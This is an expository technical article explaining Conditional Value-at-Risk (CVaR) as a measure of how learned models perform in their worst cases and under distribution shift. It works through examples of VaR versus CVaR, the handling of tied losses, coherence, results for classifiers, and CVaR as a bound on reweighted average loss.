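# Conditional Value-at-Risk as a Measure of How Learned Models Perform under Distribution Shift

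## What CVaR measures and what average loss leaves out

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, for example the worst 5%. Finance researchers developed it around 2000 to describe how much a portfolio could lose in bad conditions. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to evaluate learned models, which are programs that developers fit to example data and then use to make predictions about new cases. People usually compare these models by their average loss. CVaR is an alternative for those who care about a model's failures as well as its typical performance, and it is also connected to how a model performs when the data change after it goes into use.

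A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, with larger numbers meaning worse predictions. If a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature, the loss might be the difference in degrees between the forecast and the actual temperature. To evaluate the model, its developers record its loss on each case in a test set, a collection of cases that were not used in training. The mean of these losses is the average loss on the test set. Developers use it to estimate the expected loss, which is the mean over every case that could arise, weighted by how likely each case is, and which cannot be observed directly.

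Consider two models and ten equally likely cases. Model A has a loss of 1.0 on all ten. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on nine of them and 5.5 on the tenth. Both average 1.0, so average loss does not distinguish them, even though B's loss is half of A's on nine cases and 5.5 times A's on the tenth. Whether this difference matters depends on how the model is used. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, name finance, healthcare and safety-critical learning as areas where rare but extreme losses can dominate performance, so expected loss can be an inadequate guide.

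The average also depends on how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose the models steer a vehicle and the tenth case is a foggy road. In a region where three roads in ten are foggy, B's average loss rises from 1.0 to 2.0, while A's stays at 1.0. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers trained or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. Because the two test averages were identical, comparing them could not show that only B was exposed to the change.

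### Value-at-Risk and CVaR

Value-at-Risk (VaR) and CVaR both describe the upper end of the loss distribution. Each requires choosing a tail fraction α, the share of worst cases to consider. With α = 0.2, the tail is the worst 20% of cases.

VaR is the loss at the edge of the tail, or more precisely, the smallest value t such that the probability of a loss above t is at most α. At α = 0.2, model A has a VaR of 1.0 because all its losses are 1.0. Model B has a VaR of 0.5 because only 10% of its cases have a loss above 0.5, which is within the permitted 20%. Model B is therefore better by VaR.

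CVaR is the average loss inside the tail. With ten cases, the worst 20% is two cases. A's two worst losses average 1.0, while B's are the 5.5 and one of the 0.5s, which average 3.0, so A is better by CVaR.

The two measures disagree because VaR is only a threshold. If B's worst loss were 550 instead of 5.5, its VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 0.5, while its CVaR would be about 275. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this "a very serious shortcoming" of VaR, because it does not measure how large the losses beyond the threshold might be and so is biased toward optimism. CVaR is never below VaR at the same α, so a low CVaR guarantees a low VaR, but the converse does not hold. VaR shows how bad a case can get before it falls among the worst 20%. This suits a requirement such as a limit on how many replies may take longer than two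 seconds, but not a setting in which the size of the failures matters.

### Two formulas

CVaR has two standard formulas, and both appear often enough in the machine-learning literature to be worth working through.

One writes CVaR as an average of upper quantiles. A quantile is a cut-off with a stated share of the cases below it, so VaR at α is the quantile with a share of 1 − α below it. The formula is

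CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du,

where L is the loss and u runs over every tail fraction from 0 up to α. The integral simply averages VaR over all those fractions. For model B, VaR is 5.5 at every tail fraction below 0.1 and 0.5 from 0.1 onward. Between 0 and 0.2, then, it is 5.5 half the time and 0.5 half the time, and the average is 3.0, as before. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that this formula matches the plain idea of an average over the worst cases for any distribution of losses, whether or not several cases share the same loss. "Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR.

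The other formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }.

Here E is the average over all cases, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss L exceeds the threshold t, or zero if it doesn't. For each t, the formula divides the average excess by α and adds t. CVaR is the smallest result across all values of t.

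For model B at α = 0.2, when t = 0.5, nine cases have no excess and the tenth has an excess of 5.0, so the average excess is 0.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.5, and adding t gives 3.0. Other thresholds give higher values, such as 5.0 at t = 0, 3.25 at t = 1.0, and 5.5 at t = 5.5.

The total is smallest when t equals VaR. Raising t by a small step adds that step to the total, but it also reduces the excess on every case above t, which lowers the total by the step times the share of cases above t, divided by α. The total therefore falls while more than α of the cases lie above t and rises once fewer than α do, and VaR is the threshold where this change happens. At that threshold, the total is VaR plus the average amount by which losses in the tail exceed it, which equals the average loss in the tail.

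In practice, this means CVaR can be computed without knowing VaR beforehand. The minimization also gives VaR, which is the lowest threshold that achieves the minimum. To train a model for low CVaR, one can adjust the model and the threshold together in a single minimization. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, the combined problem is convex too. VaR offers no comparable shortcut, and Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that it can have many separate local minima when computed from a finite list of scenarios.

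### When the tail cuts through tied losses

With ten cases and α = 0.15, the tail contains one and a half cases. For Model B, these are the worst case, which has a loss of 5.5 and a weight of 0.10, and half of one of the nine cases tied at 0.5, which has a weight of 0.05. The CVaR is therefore (0.10 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.15, or about 3.83.

Two common shortcuts give the wrong CVaR here. Averaging all losses at or above VaR, which is 0.5, includes all nine tied cases and gives 1.0. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR excludes all nine and gives 5.5. In their 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR always lies between these two averages, and strictly between them whenever the edge of the tail falls partway through a group of tied losses and some loss lies above the group. Their remedy, applied above, is to split the tied group and count only the part needed to bring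 the tail to exactly α.

The shortcuts are correct when no single loss value has positive probability, as in a continuous distribution, which is why they persist. Mulumudi and colleagues first define CVaR as the average of losses at or above VaR, then give the minimum formula, which holds in general. For model B at α = 0.2, the first definition gives 1.0 instead of 3.0 and erases the difference between B and A.

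Ties are common in model evaluation, especially when the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If a classifier gets 3 of 100 test cases wrong, the worst 5% consists of those three errors and two correct answers, so the CVaR is 0.6. The 95th percentile loss is 0, so averaging all losses at or above it would give 0.03, and averaging only the losses above it would give 1. Splitting the tied cases at the 5% cutoff or using the minimum formula avoids these errors.

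### The choice of α, and two conventions for writing it

At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, and CVaR is the average loss. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss that can occur. Values of α in between give a CVaR between these two. Model B's CVaR varies with α as shown below, while model A's is 1.0 at every α.

| Tail fraction α | VaR of model B | CVaR of model B |
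|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

CVaR reaches B's maximum loss at α = 0.1 and stays there as α decreases further. With finitely many cases, CVaR always equals the maximum loss once α is no larger than the worst case's share of the distribution. On a test set of 100 cases, for instance, CVaR at α = 0.01 depends on one prediction, which suggests that CVaR is hard to estimate from few samples.

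VaR can jump as α changes. B's VaR is 0.5 at α = 0.1 and 5.5 at any smaller α, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 9% would reverse the VaR ranking of the two models. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR changes continuously with α and never falls as α shrinks. For B it is 5.5 at α = 0.1 and about 5.05 at α = 0.11. In this example, A has the lower CVaR at every α below 1, so the choice of α affects only the margin. Where one model has worse extremes and another has more moderately bad cases, the choice can decide the ranking, and the mathematics does not determine which α to use.

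Papers also differ in how they write the level. Acerbi and Tasche state the tail fraction, as do Mulumudi and colleagues, so 0.05 means the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev state the share of cases outside the tail, typically 0.95 or 0.99, and write it as α. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) still uses the second convention, so a level of 0.99 means the worst 1%, and a level of 0 gives the mean. Subtracting from 1 converts one to the other, but the reader has to know which convention a paper uses. "CVaR at 0.9" for model B is 5.5 if it means the worst 10% and about 1.06 if it means the worst 90%. Some finance papers, including Acerbi and Tasche's, also work with profits instead of losses, so the bad tail is at the low end and the signs flip.

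### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and gave the name "coherent" to any measure that has them all. Their subject was financial positions. Restated for prediction losses, the properties are:

- Monotonicity. If one model's loss is no larger than another's on every case, its measured risk is no larger either.
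- Translation invariance. Adding the same amount to every loss raises the measure by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity. Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number, so a change of units cannot alter a ranking.
- Subadditivity. If a loss is the sum of two parts, its measure is at most the sum of the measures of the parts.

CVaR has all four properties, while VaR has the first three but can violate subadditivity. For example, a system might read ten invoices and extract an amount and a date from each. Its loss on the amounts is 0.5 for nine invoices and 5.5 for one. Its loss on the dates is the same, except that the 5.5 falls on a different invoice. At α = 0.15, VaR is 0.5 for each part. The combined loss is 1.0 on eight invoices and 6.0 on two. Two in ten is more than 15%, so the VaR of the combined loss is 6.0, while the VaRs of the parts sum to only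 1.0. Someone who checked each part by VaR would have missed that a fifth of the invoices contain a serious error. The CVaR of the combined loss is also 6.0, but each part has a CVaR of 3.83, and their sum of 7.67 is a valid upper limit on the combined CVaR.

In finance, the argument for subadditivity is that merging two portfolios diversifies them, so the measured risk should not exceed the sum of the separate risks. That reasoning does not carry over directly to comparing two models, because their losses are not added together. It partly applies when a loss has several components, as with the invoices, and when developers blend models by averaging their predictions. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, the blend's loss on any case is at most the average of the two models' losses. Because CVaR is coherent, the blend's CVaR is then at most the average of their CVaRs. The blend's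 VaR, however, can exceed the average of their VaRs. For example, two models that each miss badly on a different case out of ten can both have a VaR of 0.5 at α = 0.15, while their blend has a VaR of 3.0.

Coherence is a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but it depends on handling ties correctly. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that neither of the two shortcuts is coherent when several outcomes share the same loss. Coherence is not a reason to prefer CVaR to average loss, because the average and the maximum also have all four properties. The main reason to prefer CVaR to the average is that CVaR is also the highest average loss that a limited reweighting of the data can produce.

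### Origin in finance

By the late 1990s VaR was so popular that regulators had written it into industry rules. Artzner and colleagues compared such quantile-based methods, the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and other systems then in use against their four properties. The coherent measure they suggested in place of VaR was hard to apply because computing it requires knowing the whole underlying probability space. Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied a practical alternative in a manuscript dated September 1999 and published in 2000, which introduced the minimum formula and tried it on a portfolio of large-company shares, government bonds and small-company shares. They chose normally distributed returns so that they could check their answer against a known one, since minimizing CVaR, VaR or variance then gives the same portfolio under the conditions they set. The manuscript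 assumed continuous losses and left ties to a later paper. Acerbi and Tasche dealt with the general case in 2001. Rockafellar and Uryasev did so independently in 2002, motivated by financial models built on a finite list of scenarios. A test set is also a finite list, so evaluators of learned models need the 2002 definition.

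## The case for average loss, and when CVaR gives the same ranking

A developer who deploys a model usually pays for all of its errors, including the small ones. If each prediction costs the developer an amount equal to its loss, 10,000 predictions cost 10,000 times their average loss. When the predictions are independent and come from the same distribution, the law of large numbers makes that average very likely to be close to the expected loss, so the model with the lower expected loss will almost certainly cost less in total.

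The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this argument for choosing by expected value in general, along with objections to it. People make some choices only a few times, so an argument about long-run averages doesn't apply to them. Trials can also depend on one another. For example, a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail, because it helps resistant bacteria spread. Neither objection matters much for a spam filter that handles millions of unrelated messages. Both matter more for a model that guides a dozen expensive decisions, or one whose errors occur together because a single unusual week affects every prediction.

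The harm from an error may also not be proportional to its size, since one error of size 10 can be much worse than ten errors of size 1. A defender of the mean can reply that the loss scale is then wrong, and that we should rescale the loss to reflect the harm and keep averaging. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this reply a mathematical basis in 1944 by proving that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms ranks the gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person must obey the axioms. Even so, someone drawn to CVaR because large errors matter more should first check whether the loss understates how bad those errors are.

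### The price of guarding against a shift

The mean is also the right target when developers know what data the model will be used on. Model A from the earlier example has a loss of 1.0 on all ten cases. Suppose a model C has a loss of 0.3 on nine cases and 5.5 on the tenth, the foggy road. C's average loss is 0.82, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.9, against 1.0 for A. Over 10,000 trips with one road in ten foggy, the total loss is about 8,200 for C and 10,000 for A, so choosing A for its lower CVaR would add about 1,800 to the total loss.

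A developer who knows that three roads in ten will be foggy should reweight the cases to match. C's average loss then becomes 1.86, and A is the better choice. The two models have the same average loss when about 13.5% of roads are foggy. C's CVaR at α = 0.2 equals the average loss it would have if half of all roads were foggy, so a developer who doesn't expect nearly that much fog has little reason to choose by CVaR.

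Caution has a similar drawback in training. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to minimize its worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the training data, and training for low CVaR is one form of it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, studied sets containing every distribution within a chosen distance r of the training data. They derived an upper limit on the excess loss after a shift, which is how much worse the model does than the best available model on the new data. As r grows, one term in the limit shrinks because the set comes closer to the new distribution, while another term, a penalty for the extra caution, grows. The corresponding limit for ordinary training has no such penalty, but it rises with the full distance between the old data and the new. If there is no shift, that distance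 is zero, and the robust method's limit still includes the penalty with no benefit to offset it. These limits use a different kind of distance from the reweighting behind CVaR, so they help explain why caution can increase loss but don't show how large the increase is for CVaR.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes the same trade-off more directly. For small sets, minimizing the worst expected cost is locally equivalent to trading expected cost against sensitivity to a shift. How good the trade-off is depends on the problem and the method. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapted a pretrained model for tabular data using two robust objectives other than CVaR. Across five benchmarks, both objectives substantially raised average worst-group accuracy,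 and mean accuracy across groups remained competitive. Because that mean doesn't weight cases by how common they were in training, it does not show how much average accuracy the adaptation would lose if no shift occurred.

### When every prediction is either right or wrong

A more technical argument applies to classifiers. Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. Its average loss is then its error rate, e.

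If e is at least α, wrong answers fill the whole tail and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller than α, the tail contains all the wrong answers, with a total weight of e, and right answers make up the rest. The losses in the tail then sum to e, and dividing by the tail's size gives e/α. Both cases fit one formula:

CVaR_α = min(1, e/α).

For three error rates it gives:

| Error rate | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
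|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

CVaR never falls as the error rate rises, so it either ranks two models the same way as error rate does or ties them. At α = 0.05, it gives the same value to a model that is wrong 6% of the time and one that is wrong 30% of the time. At α = 0.1, the gap between error rates of 4% and 6% grows from 0.02 to 0.2, but this only changes the scale, and the sampling error also grows tenfold.

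Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved this formula and used it to show that, among deterministic classifiers, any model with the lowest error rate on a dataset also has the lowest CVaR on it. If that lowest error rate is below α, the two criteria select exactly the same models. Zhai and colleagues called the result "very pessimistic", since training for CVaR cannot produce a deterministic classifier that beats the most accurate one on CVaR.

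They were extending an earlier, more general theorem. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) considered an adversary who may reweight the data, provided the new distribution stays within a fixed f-divergence of the old one. An f-divergence measures how far density ratios are from 1; the best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the adversary gains only by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. All wrong answers have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which of them receive the weight, and the worst case depends only on the ordinary error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error rate ranks any two models in the same order as the ordinary error rate, until the worst-case rate reaches 1. A developer who tunes a model's settings by its worst-case error rate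 will therefore choose the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

### Training with a stand-in loss

Developers seldom train on the right-or-wrong loss, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Instead they use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. One example is the logistic loss, which is small for a confident right answer and grows as a wrong answer becomes more confident. The formula above does not apply to surrogate losses, because they can take values other than 0 and 1.

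Hu and colleagues obtained two further results for surrogates, under stronger assumptions. One assumes that the model can be any function, that training uses the true distribution instead of a sample, and that the function defining the divergence is differentiable. It also assumes that the surrogate treats the classes symmetrically and is calibrated, meaning that minimizing it under these ideal conditions also minimizes the error rate. Robust training then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate possible classifier for the training distribution. Every other solution agrees with that classifier wherever the adversary's distribution puts weight.

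Their other result allows limited models and finite data but covers only models with a single numerical output, such as binary classifiers. Any point where robust training can converge is also one where ordinary training can converge with a steeper surrogate, which reacts more strongly to large losses. Under a mild condition, the steeper surrogate is still calibrated, so robust training still aims to minimize errors on the original distribution but is more sensitive to outliers. Robust training and ordinary training with the original surrogate can still produce different classifiers, since a limited model can have different optima under different surrogates.

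In experiments with linear classifiers, Hu and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler version of robust training had a higher average error rate than ordinary training in all twelve comparisons they reported. The smallest increase, from 15.3% to 15.4% on a census dataset, is within the noise, while the largest was from 17.5% to 28.0% on a letter-recognition task. By their theorem, a classifier with a higher average error rate cannot have a lower worst-case error rate. Robust training did achieve the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, so the optimization worked, but it did not reduce either error rate.

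Their remedy was to make the adversary reweight whole groups of cases, such as classes, instead of single cases. Averaging within groups first turns right-or-wrong losses into group error rates, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so the worst-case and overall error rates can rank models differently. On another version of the letter task, this raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3% and cut worst-case error over reweighted classes from 36.6% to 22.5%. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) applies a related idea to evaluation by measuring a model on the worst subpopulation above a given size.

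The surrogate results do not fully cover CVaR. Zhai and colleagues describe CVaR as a limiting case of robust criteria based on divergences. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extended the right-or-wrong result to many other criteria, including VaR, but had to exclude CVaR from its theorem on surrogates. CVaR ignores differences among losses below its threshold, so a model could have the lowest possible CVaR on the surrogate without having the lowest error rate.

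Holland also built a small example in which CVaR on a graded loss ranks classifiers differently from the error rate. Two classifiers always give opposite answers. With numbers that fit his construction, the first is right on 90% of cases with a logistic loss of 0.13, and wrong on an outlying 10% with a loss of 4.02. The second is wrong on the 90% with a loss of 2.13, and right on the outliers with a loss of 0.02. At α = 0.1 the first has a CVaR of 4.02 and the second has 2.13. CVaR on the surrogate therefore ranks the second classifier higher, even though it is wrong on 90% of cases, because its mistakes are less confident. A CVaR ranking that differs from the error-rate ranking is therefore not always useful. The average logistic losses, 0.52 and 1.92, sensibly rank the first classifier higher.

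### Choosing among several models at random

Zhai and colleagues avoid their own negative result by using randomized models. They train several classifiers and draw one at random for each prediction. The loss on a case is then the probability of a wrong answer, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose five classifiers are each right on 90% of cases, and no two are wrong on the same case. Then exactly one of the five is wrong on each case in one half of the data, and all five are right on the other half. Drawing one classifier at random gives an expected loss of 0.2 on each case in the first half and 0 on each case in the second. The average loss is still 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the five. Zhai and colleagues proved that a randomized model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic model with the same average error rate.

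The improvement comes from averaging over the random draw before taking the worst 10%. After the draws, one prediction in ten is still wrong, so the worst 10% of predictions are all errors. Randomizing spreads the errors out so that no case is certain to fail. This helps if the same people or inputs return many times, but much less if each case comes up once and a single failure does the damage. Zhai and colleagues point out a problem with repeated use, which is that someone refused a credit card by a randomized model could keep applying until it approved them.

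The five classifiers in this example would be better used in a majority vote, which is deterministic and would be right on every case, giving an average loss and a CVaR of zero. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares only models within a given family, because the vote was not one of the original five. On two image benchmarks and two datasets common in fairness research, the randomized ensembles of Zhai and colleagues did achieve lower CVaR than a single classifier when α was small, partly by giving up accuracy on the majority of cases.

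### Graded scores when failures are rare

Graded losses do not by themselves make CVaR informative. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, proved that CVaR is a linear function of the mean whenever less-than-perfect outcomes are rarer than α. They work with scores where higher is better; restated for losses, the formula is

CVaR_α = (average loss − (1 − α) × best loss) / α,

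where the best loss is the lowest one that can occur. The tail has room for every imperfect outcome, so all the cases outside it have the best loss. The average loss is therefore α times CVaR plus (1 − α) times the best loss, and rearranging gives the formula. When the best loss is zero, CVaR is simply the average loss divided by α. Mulumudi and colleagues give this version too, and it also holds when the share of nonzero losses is exactly α.

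The formula guarantees that average loss and CVaR rank two models the same way only if both models have the same best loss and reach it on enough cases. Models A and B from the earlier example don't meet this condition, because B's loss is usually 0.5 and A's is never below 1.0. This is why CVaR could separate them even though their average losses were equal.

An example from Bourigault and colleagues shows when average loss and CVaR stop giving the same ranking. Converted to losses, the example compares a model D, which has a loss of 1 on 4% of cases, 0.5 on 8% and 0 on the remaining 88%, with a model E, which has a loss of 0.5 on 18% of cases and 0 on the rest.

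| | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Model E | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

At α = 0.2 the tail includes all the imperfect outcomes of both models, so CVaR is five times the average and gives the same ranking. At α = 0.1 the tail is too small to include them all. D's tail contains its complete failures while E's contains only half-failures, so the ranking reverses. CVaR adds information here because the losses are graded and imperfect outcomes occur with probability greater than α.

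Bourigault and colleagues tested how often this matters for language models that answer a question and then review their answer. For each question, they estimated CVaR as the average score over the worst 10% of runs. They compared two plans for which steps to sample most, one based on each step's effect on CVaR and the other on its effect on the mean. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company reports, the two plans were usually identical, and sampling by the mean gave the more accurate CVaR estimate in 15 of 16 settings. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where imperfect runs were more frequent, the plans differed. With a scoring rule that gave confident mistakes nearly no credit, sampling by CVaR was more accurate in 23 of 24 settings. These experiments concern the allocation of test runs and do not count how often two models swap ranks, but they suggest checking whether the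 share of outcomes below the best score exceeds α before using CVaR to compare models.

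## The case for CVaR over single test cases: a bound on loss under reweighted data

Average loss measures how a model performs on data like the test data. CVaR at level α also bounds the average loss after the data change, as long as no case becomes more than 1/α times as likely. For example, if a model's CVaR at α = 0.25 is 1.1, its average loss is at most 1.1 under any new distribution in which no case is more than four times as likely as before.

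### Why CVaR is the worst reweighted average

Let P be the distribution that the test cases come from and Q a new one. The density ratio w of a case is how many times more likely it is under Q than under P. Multiplying each loss by its density ratio and averaging under P gives the average loss under Q. Suppose that w is never above 1/α. Then for any threshold t,

E_Q[L] ≤ t + E_Q[(L − t)₊] = t + E_P[w(L − t)₊] ≤ t + E_P[(L − t)₊]/α.

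The first inequality holds because a loss never exceeds t plus its excess over t. The equality rewrites the average under Q as a weighted average under P, and the last inequality follows from the cap on w. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the minimum of the final expression over t is CVaR at α. The bound holds for every t, including the minimizing one, so the average loss under Q is at most CVaR at α.

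One distribution that reaches this limit gives a weight of 1/α to the worst fraction α of cases, splitting ties where necessary, and zero to the rest. These weights average to 1, as required, and the average loss under them equals the average over the tail. CVaR is therefore the largest average loss that any permitted Q can produce.

*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) also writes this for a finite list of cases. If case i has probability p_i, its new probability can be anything from 0 to p_i/α, as long as the new probabilities sum to 1. The average loss is highest when the worst case gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. For model B on its ten roads at α = 0.2, each cap is 0.5. The foggy road gets 0.5 and the other roads share the remaining 0.5, which gives 3.0 as before.

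CVaR also measures how the model performs on subpopulations of the present data. A subpopulation Q with share β satisfies P = βQ + (1 − β)R, where R is everyone else. No case can be more than 1/β times as likely in Q as in P, so a share of at least α keeps the density ratio at or below 1/α. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds 1/α, then αQ never exceeds P, so Q is a subpopulation with share α and the rest of P is the remainder. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this equivalence to describe CVaR at α as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. At α = 0.05, no subpopulation that makes up 5% or more of the data has a higher average loss than the CVaR. The members of a subpopulation need not share any feature, so they can be just the cases on which the model did badly.

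### A group that grows from 10% to 40%

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on one group of users and 0.5 on everyone else, and the group then grows.

| | Loss | Share before | Share after | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing group | 2.0 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Everyone else | 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |

When the group grows from 10% to 40% of cases, the average loss rises from 0.65 to 1.1. The largest density ratio is 4, so the matching tail fraction is 1/4. The worst quarter of the original cases contains the whole group and another 15% of cases from everyone else, so CVaR at α = 0.25 is (0.10 × 2.0 + 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.1. A developer could have computed this CVaR before the shift, without knowing which group would grow.

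The loss under the real shift equals the limit here, even though the worst reweighting differs from the real shift. The worst reweighting quadruples the weight of a sixth of the other users and drops the rest, while the real shift cuts the weight of each by a third. Because all of these users have a loss of 0.5, the way weight is divided among them doesn't affect the average loss.

### Uniform performance across unknown groups

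Duchi and Namkoong want models that perform well on almost all inputs. A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on a minority, and one of their examples is speech recognition that handles some people's accents badly. Developers who know the groups can measure the loss on each one, but often they don't know the groups or can't record who belongs to them. For example, US law generally prohibits lenders from asking loan applicants about race, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. A bound on loss that holds for every subpopulation above a given size needs no group labels.

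Duchi and Namkoong study a family of limits on reweighting based on f-divergences. They show that the worst-case average loss under each limit, like CVaR, depends only on losses above some threshold. A model that is robust to an unknown reweighting must therefore do well on its hardest cases.

They also prove that training for low CVaR can favor a minority that nobody has labeled. Suppose 90% of measurements scatter around 0 and 10% scatter around 10, with the same normally distributed noise, and the task is to choose one number with low squared error. At α = 1 the best choice is the overall mean, 1. As α approaches 0, the best choice approaches 5, midway between the two groups. The minority's squared error, apart from noise, falls from 81 to 25, while the majority's rises from 1 to 25 and the average rises from 9 to 25. The best choice would still approach 5 if the minority were only one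 measurement in a million. A developer who accepts the argument for uniform performance therefore still has to decide how small a group can be and still count.

The argument supports CVaR as a measure even if training for robustness doesn't work. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large empirical study in which reweighting methods did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets.

### Choosing α from an expected shift

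The guarantee can be used to choose α by estimating the largest density ratio the shift could produce and taking its reciprocal. If a group could grow from share p to share q while the mix of cases inside and outside it stays the same, the largest ratio is q/p, so α should be p/q. For growth from 1% to 5%, α should be 0.2, and for growth from 1% to 40%, it should be 0.025. If the group could shrink instead, cases outside it become more common, and the largest ratio is (1 − q)/(1 − p). When independent traits shift together, their ratios multiply, so if night driving doubles and fog triples, foggy nights become six times as common in the data.

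A developer worried about existing users can set α to the share of the smallest group that matters. To bound CVaR after a shift, and not only average loss, the developer can divide the tail fraction by the largest density ratio. If the shift makes cases up to four times as likely, the worst 10% of shifted cases can have density ratios of up to 40 relative to the original data, so their average loss is at most the original CVaR at α = 0.10/4 = 0.025.

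Past data can inform the estimate, such as how much each group's share has changed from year to year. Related methods exist for other kinds of robust training. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) chooses the size of its set of possible shifts based on how likely each feature is to change, as estimated from historical data or expert judgment. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses any available data from the new population, and its set shrinks as those data accumulate.

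Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose the robustness setting as an open question and offer two heuristics for training. One is to sort the data into five equal groups by the value to be predicted, hold out a fifth of each group, and pick the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune the setting on a small dataset from a group known to be harder than average. In a simulation, 100 observations from such a group were enough to choose a model that did well on a harder group absent from the training data, with only slightly higher average loss. Neither heuristic gives a guarantee for shifts larger than the chosen setting allows.

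### Why the limit is often loose

A shift changes the average loss by exactly the covariance, under the old distribution, between the density ratio and the loss. If the cases that become more common are neither harder nor easier on average than the rest, the average loss stays the same. CVaR is always calculated for the shift in which the hardest cases gain the most weight.

In the example of the growing group, suppose the other users still have an average loss of 0.5, but a sixth of them, or 15% of all users, have a loss of 3.0 and the rest have a loss of 0. The average over all users is still 0.65 before the shift and 1.1 after it, but CVaR at α = 0.25 is now 2.6. The worst reweighting quadruples the share of users with a loss of 3.0, although the actual shift made them less common.

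A developer who can also say how much less likely any case might become gets a tighter limit. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* considers shifts that leave a share 1 − ε of the data distributed as before and reweight only the remaining ε. The worst average loss is then (1 − ε) times the old average plus ε times CVaR. In the example, no case becomes less than two-thirds as likely, so ε is 1/3. An overall density ratio of at most 4 allows ratios of up to 10 in the reweighted third, so its CVaR uses α = 0.1. The limit is 2/3 × 0.65 + 1/3 × 3.0, or about 1.43, which is much closer to the true loss of 1.1 than the earlier limit of 2.6.

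A loose bound can also make comparisons between models misleading. A model with a lower CVaR has a lower worst-case loss, but each model has its own worst reweighting, and the one that occurs may not be the worst for both. The original model has a loss of 2.0 on the growing group and 0.5 elsewhere. Suppose a second model has a loss of 2.4 on a different 10% of users and 0.5 on everyone else, including the growing group. Its CVaR at α = 0.25 is higher, at 1.26 against 1.1, but its average loss after the shift is lower, at about 0.63 against 1.1.

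Some of the reweightings that CVaR allows may be impossible. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier method for training agents to imitate demonstrations. The situations an agent meets depend on how it acts, but the earlier method guarded against mixtures of situations that no behavior could produce. The paper's method excludes them.

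Random noise in the outcomes is a more common cause of pessimism. Suppose that for every input, chance alone makes the loss 0 half the time and 2 half the time. The average loss is 1.0 whatever the mix of inputs, but CVaR at α = 0.25 is 2.0 because the "subpopulation" it averages over contains only unlucky cases. Duchi and colleagues therefore call CVaR over single cases conservative when only the inputs are expected to shift. They propose computing CVaR over the expected loss for each input, which gives a lower value unless the input fully determines the outcome. Estimating these expected losses requires several outcomes per input, or an assumption that expected loss varies smoothly between similar inputs. Averaging within known groups before computing CVaR also reduces the effect of noise.

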